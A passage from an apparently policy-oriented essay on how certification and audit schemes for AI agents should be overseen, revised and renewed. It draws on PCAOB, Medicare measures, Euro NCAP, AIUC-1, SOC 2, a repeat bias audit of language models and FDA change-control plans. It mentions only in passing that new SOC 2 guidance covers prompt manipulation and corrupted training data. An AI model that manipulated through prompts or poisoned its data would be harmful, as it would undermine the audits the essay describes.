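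This arrangement gives firms a strong reason to fix problems and less reason to hide them from inspectors. But it withholds information that would help investors and companies compare audit firms, which makes reputation less effective. A certification scheme could limit this drawback by publishing the number and type of private criticisms each year without naming the firms.

Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports that PCAOB inspections of the six largest firms showed better results in 2026. Audits may have improved, but the results could also reflect more lenient inspectors or firms that have learned which audits inspectors choose. An independent measure, such as the number of accounts that companies later had to correct, would help distinguish these explanations.

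The board is changing quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026) reports that its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, warned in June that the board could become obsolete unless it modernised. He plans to base inspections on a new quality control standard, QC 1000, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. A speaker quoted in PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets* welcomed more attention to quality control but hesitated to abandon reviews of individual audits, because these may have done the most to improve auditing.

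That caution seems justified, since a firm can have excellent written procedures and still do poor audits. In June the board also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). If both changes go ahead, the board will rely more on the firms' quality-control systems while fewer outsiders check them.

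In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it set up five new enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It also approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The strategy includes an overhaul of inspections to find poor audits faster.

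### A similar body for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for the most advanced AI. This non-profit organisation could punish poor auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the organisation would be free to innovate as fast as the private sector. They also recommend an accreditation programme run by the people and organisations that evaluate AI, with several tiers and extra endorsements for specialists.

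These proposals can work together, but a government might prefer to rely on accreditation alone. Accreditation needs no new regulator, and national accreditors such as UKAS already know how to assess certification bodies. Tiers of accreditation would let a small organisation qualify for simple audits before it was qualified to audit a whole AI developer. An accreditation programme could also change its criteria without waiting for the government, and a change of political leadership would affect it less.

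An accreditor that checks qualifications and procedures may never discover that a competent auditor is leaving things out. In Gujarat, the state approved its auditors, renewed their approval every two years and could revoke it, yet false reports were common until somebody repeated the measurements. Accreditation could also create conflicts of interest. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and organisations like these would both run the programme and apply to it.

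A public oversight board for AI audits would have its own problems. The PCAOB inspects audits against detailed standards, whereas standards for auditing AI developers are still at an early stage. The board would need inspectors with rare technical skills, and would probably have to recruit many of them from the auditors and developers it oversaw. It would also need access to the confidential evidence behind an audit, through either developers' consent or a legal requirement.

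Some checking could start before either institution exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. These studies would be most informative if the researchers repeated part of each audit, as the engineers in Gujarat did, instead of only reading the reports. The researchers could not remove a bad auditor, but their findings would give customers some basis for judging an auditor's reputation.

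None of these arrangements changes who pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want to standardise the terms of audits so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay. Randomly assigning auditors to developers would be difficult at first, because few organisations can audit a leading AI developer. A central fund could start sooner, and if all the leading developers paid into it, an auditor's income would depend less on pleasing any one of them. However, a developer could still respond to a critical report by refusing access the next time.

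## Revising what a scheme measures

Suppose the association behind the invented scheme pays its certification bodies from a central fund and has engineers repeat some of the tests, so that the scores are accurate. Five years later, nearly every agent passes. The scores are still accurate, but a bank can't use them to choose between two agents, and the association can't use them to find out what agents still do badly. Better auditing will not help, because the test itself is no longer informative.

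### Why measures wear out

Meyer (2010) argues in *The running down of performance measures* that people change their behaviour in response to a measure, which makes it a poorer guide to who performs well or badly. Encyclopedia's *Performance Paradox* (2022) traces this idea to a theory that Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta proposed in 1994. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, defines the performance paradox as a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself.

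Scores can bunch together near the top for different reasons. The agents may have improved, in which case the association can move on from the old scenarios to harder problems. Or companies may have learned to score well without improving their agents, as Goodhart's law predicts, in which case the old problems remain and the association needs new scenarios on the same subjects. Or the companies with the worst agents may have stopped applying, which raises the average even though no agent has improved. Those agents may still be serving customers without a certificate.

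According to the Encyclopedia entry, organisations keep adding measures, and the new ones tend to correlate weakly with the old. If the association replaced its worn-out scenarios with new ones that ranked the 40 agents in exactly the same order, the new scenarios would add little information. If the new ranking were very different, this year's certificate would mean something different from last year's, and the scores alone would not show which test was better. To find out, the association would have to check which ranking better matched customers' complaints.

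### Medicare's rule for worn-out measures

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, collects hundreds of measures of the care it pays for. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), needs a routine way to decide which ones have worn out. In CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017), which concerns dialysis clinics, a measure is "topped out" if it meets both of these conditions:

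1. The 75th percentile of the scores is statistically indistinguishable from the 90th, meaning that it lies within two standard errors of it.
2. The truncated coefficient of variation is at most 0.10.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it measures the spread of scores relative to their average. "Truncated" means that CMS first removes the highest and lowest 5% of scores so that a few extreme results don't distort the calculation. CMS had already applied the same two conditions in August 2014, when it removed 18 measures from its hospital reporting programme, as Morning Consult reported.

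Suppose the association in the invented scheme looks at each agent's first attempt at the test, including failed attempts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that trimming the extremes makes no difference.

| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 70 | 95 |
| Standard deviation | 14 | 3 |
| Coefficient of variation | 14 ÷ 70 = 0.20 | 3 ÷ 95 = 0.03 |
| Share reaching the 90% pass mark, if scores follow a bell curve | 8% | 95% |

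By the second condition, the test was useful in the first year and had clearly topped out by the fifth.

The first condition works badly for a scheme of this size. On a bell curve, the 75th and 90th percentiles are about 0.61 standard deviations apart. Two standard errors of the 90th percentile come to about 0.54 standard deviations with 40 agents and 0.62 with 30. In both years, the percentiles would therefore narrowly count as different with 40 agents, and would count as indistinguishable with 30. The result depends on the number of agents and the shape of the curve, and hardly at all on how tightly the scores have bunched. Medicare doesn't face this problem because it has thousands of hospitals, but many certification schemes would.

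The second condition has a weakness that matters more for safety, which is that its result depends on whether the association counts successful calls or mishandled ones. An agent that scores 98% mishandles two calls in 100, and one that scores 92% mishandles eight, so customers of the second agent are four times as likely to suffer a mistake. If the association counted mishandled calls, the fifth-year mean would be 5, the standard deviation would still be 3, and the coefficient of variation would be 0.60. The same test on the same agents would then be far from topped out. A scheme that certifies safety should therefore look at failures before it retires a test.

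High scores can also come from an unrepresentative group. Another CMS programme adjusts the pay of individual clinicians, who choose many of the measures they report. According to Healthmonix's *2020 Topped Out MIPS Quality Measures*, a measure had topped out that year if the median score was at least 95% and the scores no longer separated clinicians in a meaningful way. CMS could remove a measure that stayed topped out for three consecutive years, subject to public comment, and could act sooner if the average was 98% or more. But over half of the topped-out measures had reporting rates below 5%, according to Radiology Business' *New data raise concern about Medicare quality payment program, radiology experts say*. Clinicians presumably prefer to report what they do well, so the scores are a poor guide to how everyone else performs.

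The institute behind that analysis is affiliated with the American College of Radiology, whose members have an interest in keeping measures they score highly on. The problem is still real, and certification has it too, because companies choose whether to apply. The association could get more representative results by occasionally running its scenarios on agents without certificates.

### The risk of slipping back

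Once a scheme stops measuring something, companies may stop doing it. Some of the best evidence comes from English family doctors, who used to receive National Health Service bonuses for meeting a long list of quality indicators. In 2014 the service dropped many of the indicators. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, followed 12 indicators that lost their bonuses and six that kept them.

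Within a year, recorded performance fell on all 12 and barely changed on the six. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had lifestyle advice on record fell by 62 percentage points. Some of these doctors probably still gave the advice but stopped recording it. Laboratory results, however, enter the records automatically, and thyroid testing among patients who needed it still fell by 12 points. This suggests that care did get worse, though by much less than the drop in recorded advice would indicate.

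A company has a reason to neglect something once it no longer has to prove it to be certified, much as it would if a bonus stopped depending on it. Morning Consult notes that CMS kept 10 of its 18 retired hospital measures for voluntary reporting. This saves hospitals work, but a hospital whose performance has slipped can stop reporting.

A small compulsory sample would be safer. Suppose the association retires 200 scenarios about privacy on which agents now succeed 98% of the time, but still draws 50 of them at random for each audit and investigates any agent that fails more than three. It would unnecessarily investigate an agent that still succeeds 98% of the time in about 2% of audits, and would miss an agent whose success rate had fallen to 80% in less than 1%. The other 150 places could go to new problems.

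### Two ways to raise a threshold

Sometimes a scheme measures the right thing but sets the threshold too low. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, raises energy-efficiency thresholds for cars and appliances. For refrigerators, for example, an official committee sets a target for all manufacturers by starting with the most efficient model on the market and allowing for expected technical progress. Manufacturers usually have three to ten years to meet it. The target applies to the average of what each company sells, so a company can keep an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones.

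Top Runner's main advantage is that its targets are hard to call impossible, because a product that meets the target, or nearly does, is already on sale. According to government figures, refrigerators became 55% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, when officials had expected about 30%. These figures don't show how much refrigerators would have improved without the scheme. They also depend on an official test that Japan revised in 2006 because refrigerators used much more electricity in homes than in the laboratory. Top Runner can raise a threshold quite efficiently, but nothing in the method reveals whether the test measures the right thing.

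Copying Top Runner would create another problem for the association, because the best score is partly luck. If all 40 agents could handle 95% of calls, the highest score among them on a 1,000-scenario test would still be about 96.5%. The association would have to retest the leading agent on fresh scenarios before making its score the target.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) relies more on judgement. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups run it, and it has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that no car could earn four stars under its criteria, but a Volvo did so within months. Euro NCAP has revised its protocols ever since, now every three years. It announces its plans well ahead so that carmakers can design for them.

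These revisions often change what Euro NCAP measures. In 2020, it replaced a frontal crash into a fixed barrier with a crash into a moving one, and began to mark cars down for the harm they would do to the other vehicle. The star rating used to combine four scores, for adults, children, people outside the car and safety technology. The 2026 protocols replaced these with scores for the stages of an accident: safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people in the crash, and rescuing them afterwards. Cars now gain credit for physical buttons for basic functions such as the horn and indicators, and for electric door handles that still work after a crash. Somebody first had to notice that touchscreens distract drivers and that rescuers could not open doors, so no method based on the best existing car would have led to those additions.

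Crash data also suggest that the older ratings reflected real safety. *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) reports that the risk of fatal injury in Swedish crashes was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The margin of error was wide, at plus or minus 32 points, and people who buy five-star cars may drive differently. Still, the study checked the ratings against outside data, and Top Runner's refrigerator figures lacked that kind of check.

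Euro NCAP can raise its requirements quickly partly because it awards stars and does not decide which cars may be sold. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for adult protection in 2005 and none in 2017 with almost the same design, yet Fiat could legally keep selling it. A company that fails a revised pass-or-fail test loses its certificate, and perhaps the customers who require one, so companies will fight such revisions harder. The body running such a scheme could reduce this resistance by awarding grades above the pass mark and tightening the top grade first.

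### The ratchet effect

A company may hold back if it knows that good results will lead to harder targets. Economists call this the ratchet effect. They noticed it in the Soviet Union, where a factory that far exceeded its target could expect a much higher one the next year, so managers took care to exceed their targets only slightly.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how strong the effect is. Suppose a company earns an amount b for each point by which it beats its target. The scheme owner then adds a fraction λ of that excess to the company's next target, and the company discounts future income at a rate r. An extra point brings in b now but reduces the company's margin over the target in every later year, by an amount that shrinks over time. After subtracting those losses, the point is worth:

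b × r / (r + λ)

If each point above its target brings an airline's supplier $10,000 in extra sales, the scheme's owner adds half of any excess to the next target, and the discount rate is 10%, then an extra point is worth only about $1,700 to the supplier. The supplier would skip any improvement that cost more than that.

A pass-or-fail certificate makes the incentive even worse, because a company gains nothing extra from the certificate by scoring well above the pass mark, and a high score may hurt it later. The company would do best to pass by a point or two each time. The association would then see 40 agents bunched just above 90% and might conclude that agents could do no better.

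The usual reply is that the owner can base the target on other companies' results. Shleifer proposed this for regulated firms such as hospitals and utilities in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). If a company's target depends only on its rivals' results, its own success cannot raise that target. An average that includes the company's own results works nearly as well. With 40 companies in the average and the other figures unchanged, the supplier's extra point would be worth about $9,800. Under Top Runner, the leading manufacturer raises its own target, but it has already reached that level, while its rivals must spend money to catch up.

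Laboratory experiments support the general idea that competition helps. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), participants played workers and employers. Workers held back substantially when tied to one employer, but almost stopped doing so when either side had to compete. However, participants competed for jobs and workers, so the experiment did not test targets based on rivals' results.

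Rivals can also agree to hold back their performance. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The three had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. A target based on rivals' results would have rewarded such an agreement by becoming easier for every member. Collusion is most likely in a field with few companies, and few companies develop the most capable AI models. It would be better to base a scheme's thresholds for those models on the harm it is meant to prevent than on the developers' results.

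### AIUC-1's quarterly revisions

Few schemes revise their requirements as often as AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that announced $15 million of initial funding in July 2025. AIUC planned from the start to insure AI agents. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) lists the standard as the first of the business's three pillars and quotes co-founder Rune Kvist as saying that private insurance had unlocked earlier technologies. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insuring agents would be mainstream within a few years, because agents are meant to do the work for their users and so create more liability.

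AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy. AIUC tests the agents itself, while separate firms audit the company's policies and controls. BSI advertises such audits in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Between the annual audits, AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Resilient Cyber explains that fewer requirements apply to an agent that only writes text than to one that can run code.

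AIUC also formally revises the standard each quarter. According to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, the update of 15 April 2026 changed or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, which are the specific safeguards companies use to meet the requirements. Many of the changes concerned how agents connect to outside tools and other agents, which they increasingly do through shared protocols. Reviewers will now pay more attention to whether the company has approved those connections, verifies the identity of whatever is at the other end, logs the agent's actions and monitors outside suppliers.

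The update shows that a scheme revised quickly can handle some changes that would otherwise require a new one. In the invented example, interactions between agents led to a separate scheme, but AIUC began to cover them within its existing standard. The number of requirements "updated or added" doesn't show whether the standard improved, because a loosened requirement would count the same as a new duty or clearer wording.

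AIUC decides what goes into the standard, with advice from outside. Schellman, the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, credits people from Anthropic with founding the standard and names the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE as development partners. A consortium of more than 60 security executives from large companies also takes part. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among its members. These companies sell or buy agents, so their executives know a good deal about the risks to businesses, but nobody on that list represents the people who talk to the agents, such as a passenger making a call. Some contributors also have a direct interest in the result. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, is a technical contributor to the standard and holds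 a certificate under it.

AIUC bases its revisions on new AI capabilities, research and real incidents, according to Sensiba, another auditor. These are sensible sources for learning what new agents can do and what has gone wrong. Comparing certified and uncertified agents as well would strengthen the evidence by showing whether the requirements prevent incidents. AIUC is unusually well placed to make that comparison for the agents it knows, because it has the test results and will see the insurance claims.

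Critics object most to that same position. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies. Zeltser also complains that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, which leaves companies free to choose what gets certified.

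AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on certified agents that cause damage. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that compulsory liability insurance for AI developers in general would make insurers risk their own capital on risk assessments.

The founders' argument holds for harms that lead to claims. If an airline's agent pays refunds to the wrong people, the airline will file a claim, and AIUC can address the problem in the next revision. But if the agent talks passengers out of refunds they are owed, most of them will never find out, and the airline will not file a claim about money it has kept. An insurer can also protect itself by raising premiums or excluding a risk from its policies, without changing the standard. And a young company needs customers now, while large claims may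 take years to arrive. The argument therefore justifies some trust in AIUC's judgement of the risks to businesses, but much less in its judgement of the risks to everyone else.

### The SOC 2 consultation

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, revises its criteria for SOC 2 reports on data protection far more slowly and openly. On 28 October 2026, it published a draft of new criteria for public comment until 15 January 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the criteria, if approved, will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, with an option to adopt them earlier. By that date, AIUC will have had time for four more quarterly revisions.

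The draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some that are no longer needed and adds others. It also adds "points of focus" on AI, including model monitoring, attempts to manipulate models through prompts, and corrupted training data. Points of focus are matters for companies and auditors to consider under each criterion, and they do not have the same force as the criteria. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA opened a second consultation in November, this one on how companies should describe the systems a SOC 2 report covers.

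The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017. In 2022, the AICPA updated the accompanying guidance, called points of focus, to address new threats but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). The requirements therefore change less often than the guidance. The drawback is that a company can fall behind the guidance and still satisfy the criteria, so new threats may go without a binding requirement for years.

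Publishing a draft for comment doesn't remove self-interest, but it makes it easier to see. The AICPA represents accountants, who sell SOC 2 audits, and audit firms comment on its drafts. PwC supported an earlier revision and observed that demand for such services was likely to grow. PwC's interest doesn't make its comment wrong, but readers who know the source can discount it accordingly. With AIUC-1, outsiders can see the result of each revision more easily than the disagreements behind it. This contrast is less sharp now that the AICPA and AIUC are partners, as Bramwell reported. The partnership could bring AIUC-1 more scrutiny, or it could let AIUC-1 benefit from the AICPA's reputation before that scrutiny has happened.

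A scheme can revise some parts faster than others. The association could let its staff replace leaked or outdated scenarios every quarter, because a mistake there affects a few questions and lasts three months. Changes to the pass mark, or to the list of harms that the test covers, affect what the certificate means, so the association should publish a draft of those changes with the evidence for them. It would also need a rule against using the fast procedure for large changes, such as a limit on how far new scenarios may move the average score of a fixed group of agents.

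### Who should decide

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which owns the best-known standard for sustainable fishing, consults widely but still ended up in a serious dispute. Its blue label appears on fish from certified fisheries. It has a council of advisers from industry and conservation groups and a separate board of technical experts, but its trustees make the final decision. After a review that began in 2018, the MSC published version 3 of its fisheries standard in October 2022. Among other changes, the new version required fisheries that keep sharks to land them with their fins attached, to stop crews from cutting off the valuable fins and dumping the rest. It also set stricter requirements for the evidence fisheries must provide about their effects on other species.

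Fishing companies objected that parts of the standard were too complicated and required data that many fisheries could not afford to collect. Conservation groups complained that it was still too lenient about the accidental killing of endangered animals. After fisheries and auditors had trouble applying the new rules, the MSC issued version 3.1 in 2024 and gave certified fisheries longer to adopt it.

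Criticism from both sides does not show that a standard strikes the right balance, though organisations often take it that way. In this case, both sides could have been right, because a standard can demand too much paperwork and still permit too much harm. A compromise between them would not have fixed either fault. Consultation shows what people want from a standard much better than it shows whether the standard works. The complaint about data was largely factual, and the MSC could have settled more of it before publication by having a varied group of fisheries go through complete assessments under the draft.

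It would make sense for the association to separate those questions. Independent experts would run the trials and publish the results. A committee of nine would then decide whether to change the test, with six votes needed for a change. Three members would come from certified companies, three from consumer groups, and three would have no stake in the result. The companies could not loosen the test alone or block a stricter one that all the other members supported. Certification bodies know how the test works in practice but benefit from one that is cheap to run, so they could attend without voting. The association would have to pay the consumer members for their time, or their seats would go to people whose employers paid them to attend.

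A balanced committee achieves little if it doesn't have to act. The association's rules could require the committee to open a review whenever first-attempt scores bunched too closely or complaints about certified agents passed a set level. The committee could still decide to change nothing, but it would have to publish its reasons. The trigger should start a review rather than change the threshold automatically, because bunched scores can have several causes.

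The committee also needs data from all 40 companies. One certification body with six clients may see a single agent that pays refunds to the wrong person and treat it as an isolated fault. Seven such cases across the whole scheme would suggest that the test misses something. The association could let certification bodies use its test only if they send in their results for each scenario and any complaints they receive. The data would go to the association, not to rival companies, which might use them to coordinate.

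All of this costs money, and the way a scheme raises it can influence its decisions. Most of the MSC's income comes from charges for using its label, mainly a royalty of about 0.5% on sales. If a stricter standard drives away a large fishery, the MSC loses the royalties on that fishery's fish. The association would have the same reason to avoid stricter standards if it depended on a fee per certificate. If a new scenario cost $500 to write and check, replacing 200 a year would cost $100,000, or $2,500 for each of the 40 companies. If the association set that fee for several years in advance and kept the money in a separate fund, it would not immediately lose the funding for the next revision when companies let their certificates lapse.

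## How long certificates and standards should last

A scheme owner with money for new scenarios still has to decide how often to write them and how long certificates issued under the old ones should remain valid. These decisions depend on how soon the product changes, which makes findings about it out of date, and how soon the risks change, which makes the standard inadequate.

If the airline's supplier replaces the underlying AI model a week after the audit, the certificate is out of date even though the test is still good. Certificates that expire sooner solve this problem, but they don't help if the agent stays the same for three years while criminals learn to imitate customers' voices. In that case the finding is still true, but passing the test no longer means that customers are safe.

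### A bias audit repeated after a year

The best evidence on how long certificates should last comes from *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which audited language models and repeated the audit a year later. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same countries. A full run took 5,400 calls to a model.

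The first runs, in September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Facchini ran the audit again in September 2026 and five weeks later, adding a model from Anthropic. The runs totaled 248,400 calls over 13 months.

One preference persisted, with founders from elite universities receiving more money in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October 2026, Facchini tried that pitch and five from other industries on six models, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not claim the preference is unfair, since a degree from a leading university might predict success. The preference was useful because it was large and common enough for a repeat audit to detect.

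The size of the preference was less stable. GPT-4.1, the only model from 2025 still available under the same name, favoured elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations in the first audit and 0.37 a year later. Five weeks after that, it was 0.38, which suggests that the drop over the year was more than variation between runs. The model's preference for French founders over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero over the same year.

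However, the evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is not strong. Once Facchini allowed for the small number of names (36) and for testing nine effects, no single change was significant, and only a joint test of all nine was (p = 0.005). Facchini also had no record from 2025 of which model had actually answered.

That gap matters because a provider can change a model in two ways. In what Facchini calls version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it relaunched Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider retires or replaces the model, as Google did in October 2026 when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In both cases, customers' software could keep using the old name. Facchini could not tell which kind of change, if either, had affected GPT-4.1.

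Replacement models differed more clearly from their predecessors. The table shows how much more money, on average, each model gave to elite founders, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Provider | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The overall pattern of preferences differed significantly in all four pairs. For the elite preference alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after Facchini corrected for the number of tests. Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day but tested the models in each of the other pairs a year apart, so something besides the new model could have contributed to those differences.

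DeepSeek's result shows how a narrow measure can mislead. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With the newer model, the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000, but the difference in funding rates rose to 33 points. A scheme that measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded a large improvement.

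Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias, while the audit evidence covers one model on one date. One proposed remedy is to audit the class, which would help a scheme decide what to test for but would not show whether a particular product passes. The elite preference ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across the 2026 runs, so a scheme with a limit of 0.5 would have passed some models and failed others.

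This is one researcher's study of one task, and Facchini settled on the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. Nobody checked whether people would read the names as intended. Facchini also repeated each model's run only once, which makes it hard to know how much models vary from run to run. Anthropic's model moved from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and Facchini can't say whether this was a lasting change or noise. The study is reasonable evidence that a year can be too long to rely on an audit, but it does not show when during the year a finding expires, so a scheme owner can't use it to choose between three months and nine.

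### How much notice providers give

A company can arrange a new audit in time only if it knows a change is coming. Facchini read the public documents of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. For ordinary models, OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before retirement, and Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI gives two to three weeks, and Google states no minimum.

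OpenAI and Mistral each retired, or announced they would retire, a model included in the study with only three months' notice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether either applied. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. The notice periods appear mainly in documentation that providers can edit at any time. Large customers may have privately negotiated better terms.

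Version drift usually has no announced date. OpenAI acknowledges that a few times a year it makes infrastructure changes that can alter a model's answers, but an airline using the model would not learn when this happened. Facchini wants providers to announce changes and to identify the exact model version in every response. A retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a change in the version record would then trigger a new audit. Companies that run a downloadable model on their own computers decide when it changes, so they don't have this problem.

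### Expiry dates, triggers and monitoring

A fixed expiry date is the simplest way to limit how long people rely on a finding. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, a bias audit counts for up to a year. But products don't change on schedule. Suppose changes that would invalidate the airline's result happen at random, once a year on average. With one-year certificates, the result would be out of date 37% of the time. Three-month certificates would cut this to 12% but require four times as many audits.

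Re-auditing after each of those changes would take one audit a year on average, the same as annual certificates, but the result would be out of date only while the airline waited for the auditor. That would be much more efficient, but somebody has to recognise which changes matter.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions fail. Under their proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. The company would warn the auditor of upcoming changes, and the certificate would carry a flag or a lower rating until the auditor had reviewed them. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification, and they warn auditors against overreacting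 to small changes.

The rule could require a re-audit whenever the airline's agent gets a new model or a new power, such as issuing refunds. After a weekly edit to the agent's instructions, the airline could run the association's open practice scenarios and keep the results for the auditor. The airline might split a large change into small edits to avoid a re-audit, so the rule should also cover their combined effect.

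Triggers fail when nobody announces the change, but monitoring can still detect its effects. Suppose the association gives the agent 200 fresh test calls every week and investigates if the agent mishandles 19 or more. An agent that still handles 95% of calls correctly would cause a false alarm about once every three years. If its success rate fell to 88%, the association would notice within a week almost nine times out of ten. A fall to 93% would trigger an investigation in only about one week in ten, so small declines could go unnoticed for months. An alarm doesn't reveal the cause, so it should lead to an audit before anyone withdraws the certificate.

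A scheme can combine these methods by using triggers for announced changes, monitoring for unannounced ones and an expiry date in case both fail. It also needs enough auditors to handle sudden peaks in demand. If 20 of the 40 certified agents use a model that its provider is retiring in three months, 20 companies will need new audits at the same time. The association could test the replacement model once in a standard agent, and then check what each company has added.

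### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have another way to avoid repeated reviews. A manufacturer in the United States must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A "predetermined change control plan" lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance, along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should contain three parts:

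- a description of each planned change, specific enough for somebody to test it;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the change, with pass criteria fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce those risks.

The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts. Regulators from several countries agreed on similar principles in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Under these principles, changes must stay within the device's original intended use, and a manufacturer may not release an update that does not meet its criteria. The FDA can seek to seize a device or obtain an injunction if a manufacturer departs from its plan. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new review.

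Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, has already been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that it classifies correctly. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and they had to confirm that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

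The fixed targets matter because comparing each update with the previous version lets small losses add up. If each update may score up to two points worse than the one before, five updates could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing.

These plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 28 had one, and 15 of those were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December of that year, so use may have grown since. The plans also require more work at the start from manufacturers and regulators.

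A certification scheme could easily adopt the idea. The airline might get advance approval to add destinations, or to move to the next version of its model if the agent scores at least 92% on fresh scenarios. Letting the agent issue refunds would fall outside the plan because that is a new use. An FDA-regulated manufacturer runs the required tests itself and can face legal action if it ignores the results. A voluntary scheme has no such threat, so its certification bodies should run the tests or repeat a sample of them.

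Advance approval works only if the company controls the change. A manufacturer can't promise to test an update before release if a model provider can change the model overnight. This problem will become more common as medical devices start to use general-purpose AI models. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices with generative AI and asked for comments on topics including how to monitor them after release.

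### Five-year and yearly reviews of standards

ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, even if no product has changed, and its national members vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. A review does not always lead to a new edition. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security management standard, went nine years between its 2013 and 2022 editions.

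Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic protection against cyberattacks, is reviewed every year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, sets the requirements, and a company, IASME, runs the scheme. IASME's *Important Update* explains that the two organisations consider feedback from across the scheme, investigations of security breaches, and audits by IASME's own staff. The breach investigations are especially valuable because they start from actual harm and can reveal weaknesses that the scheme's questions miss.

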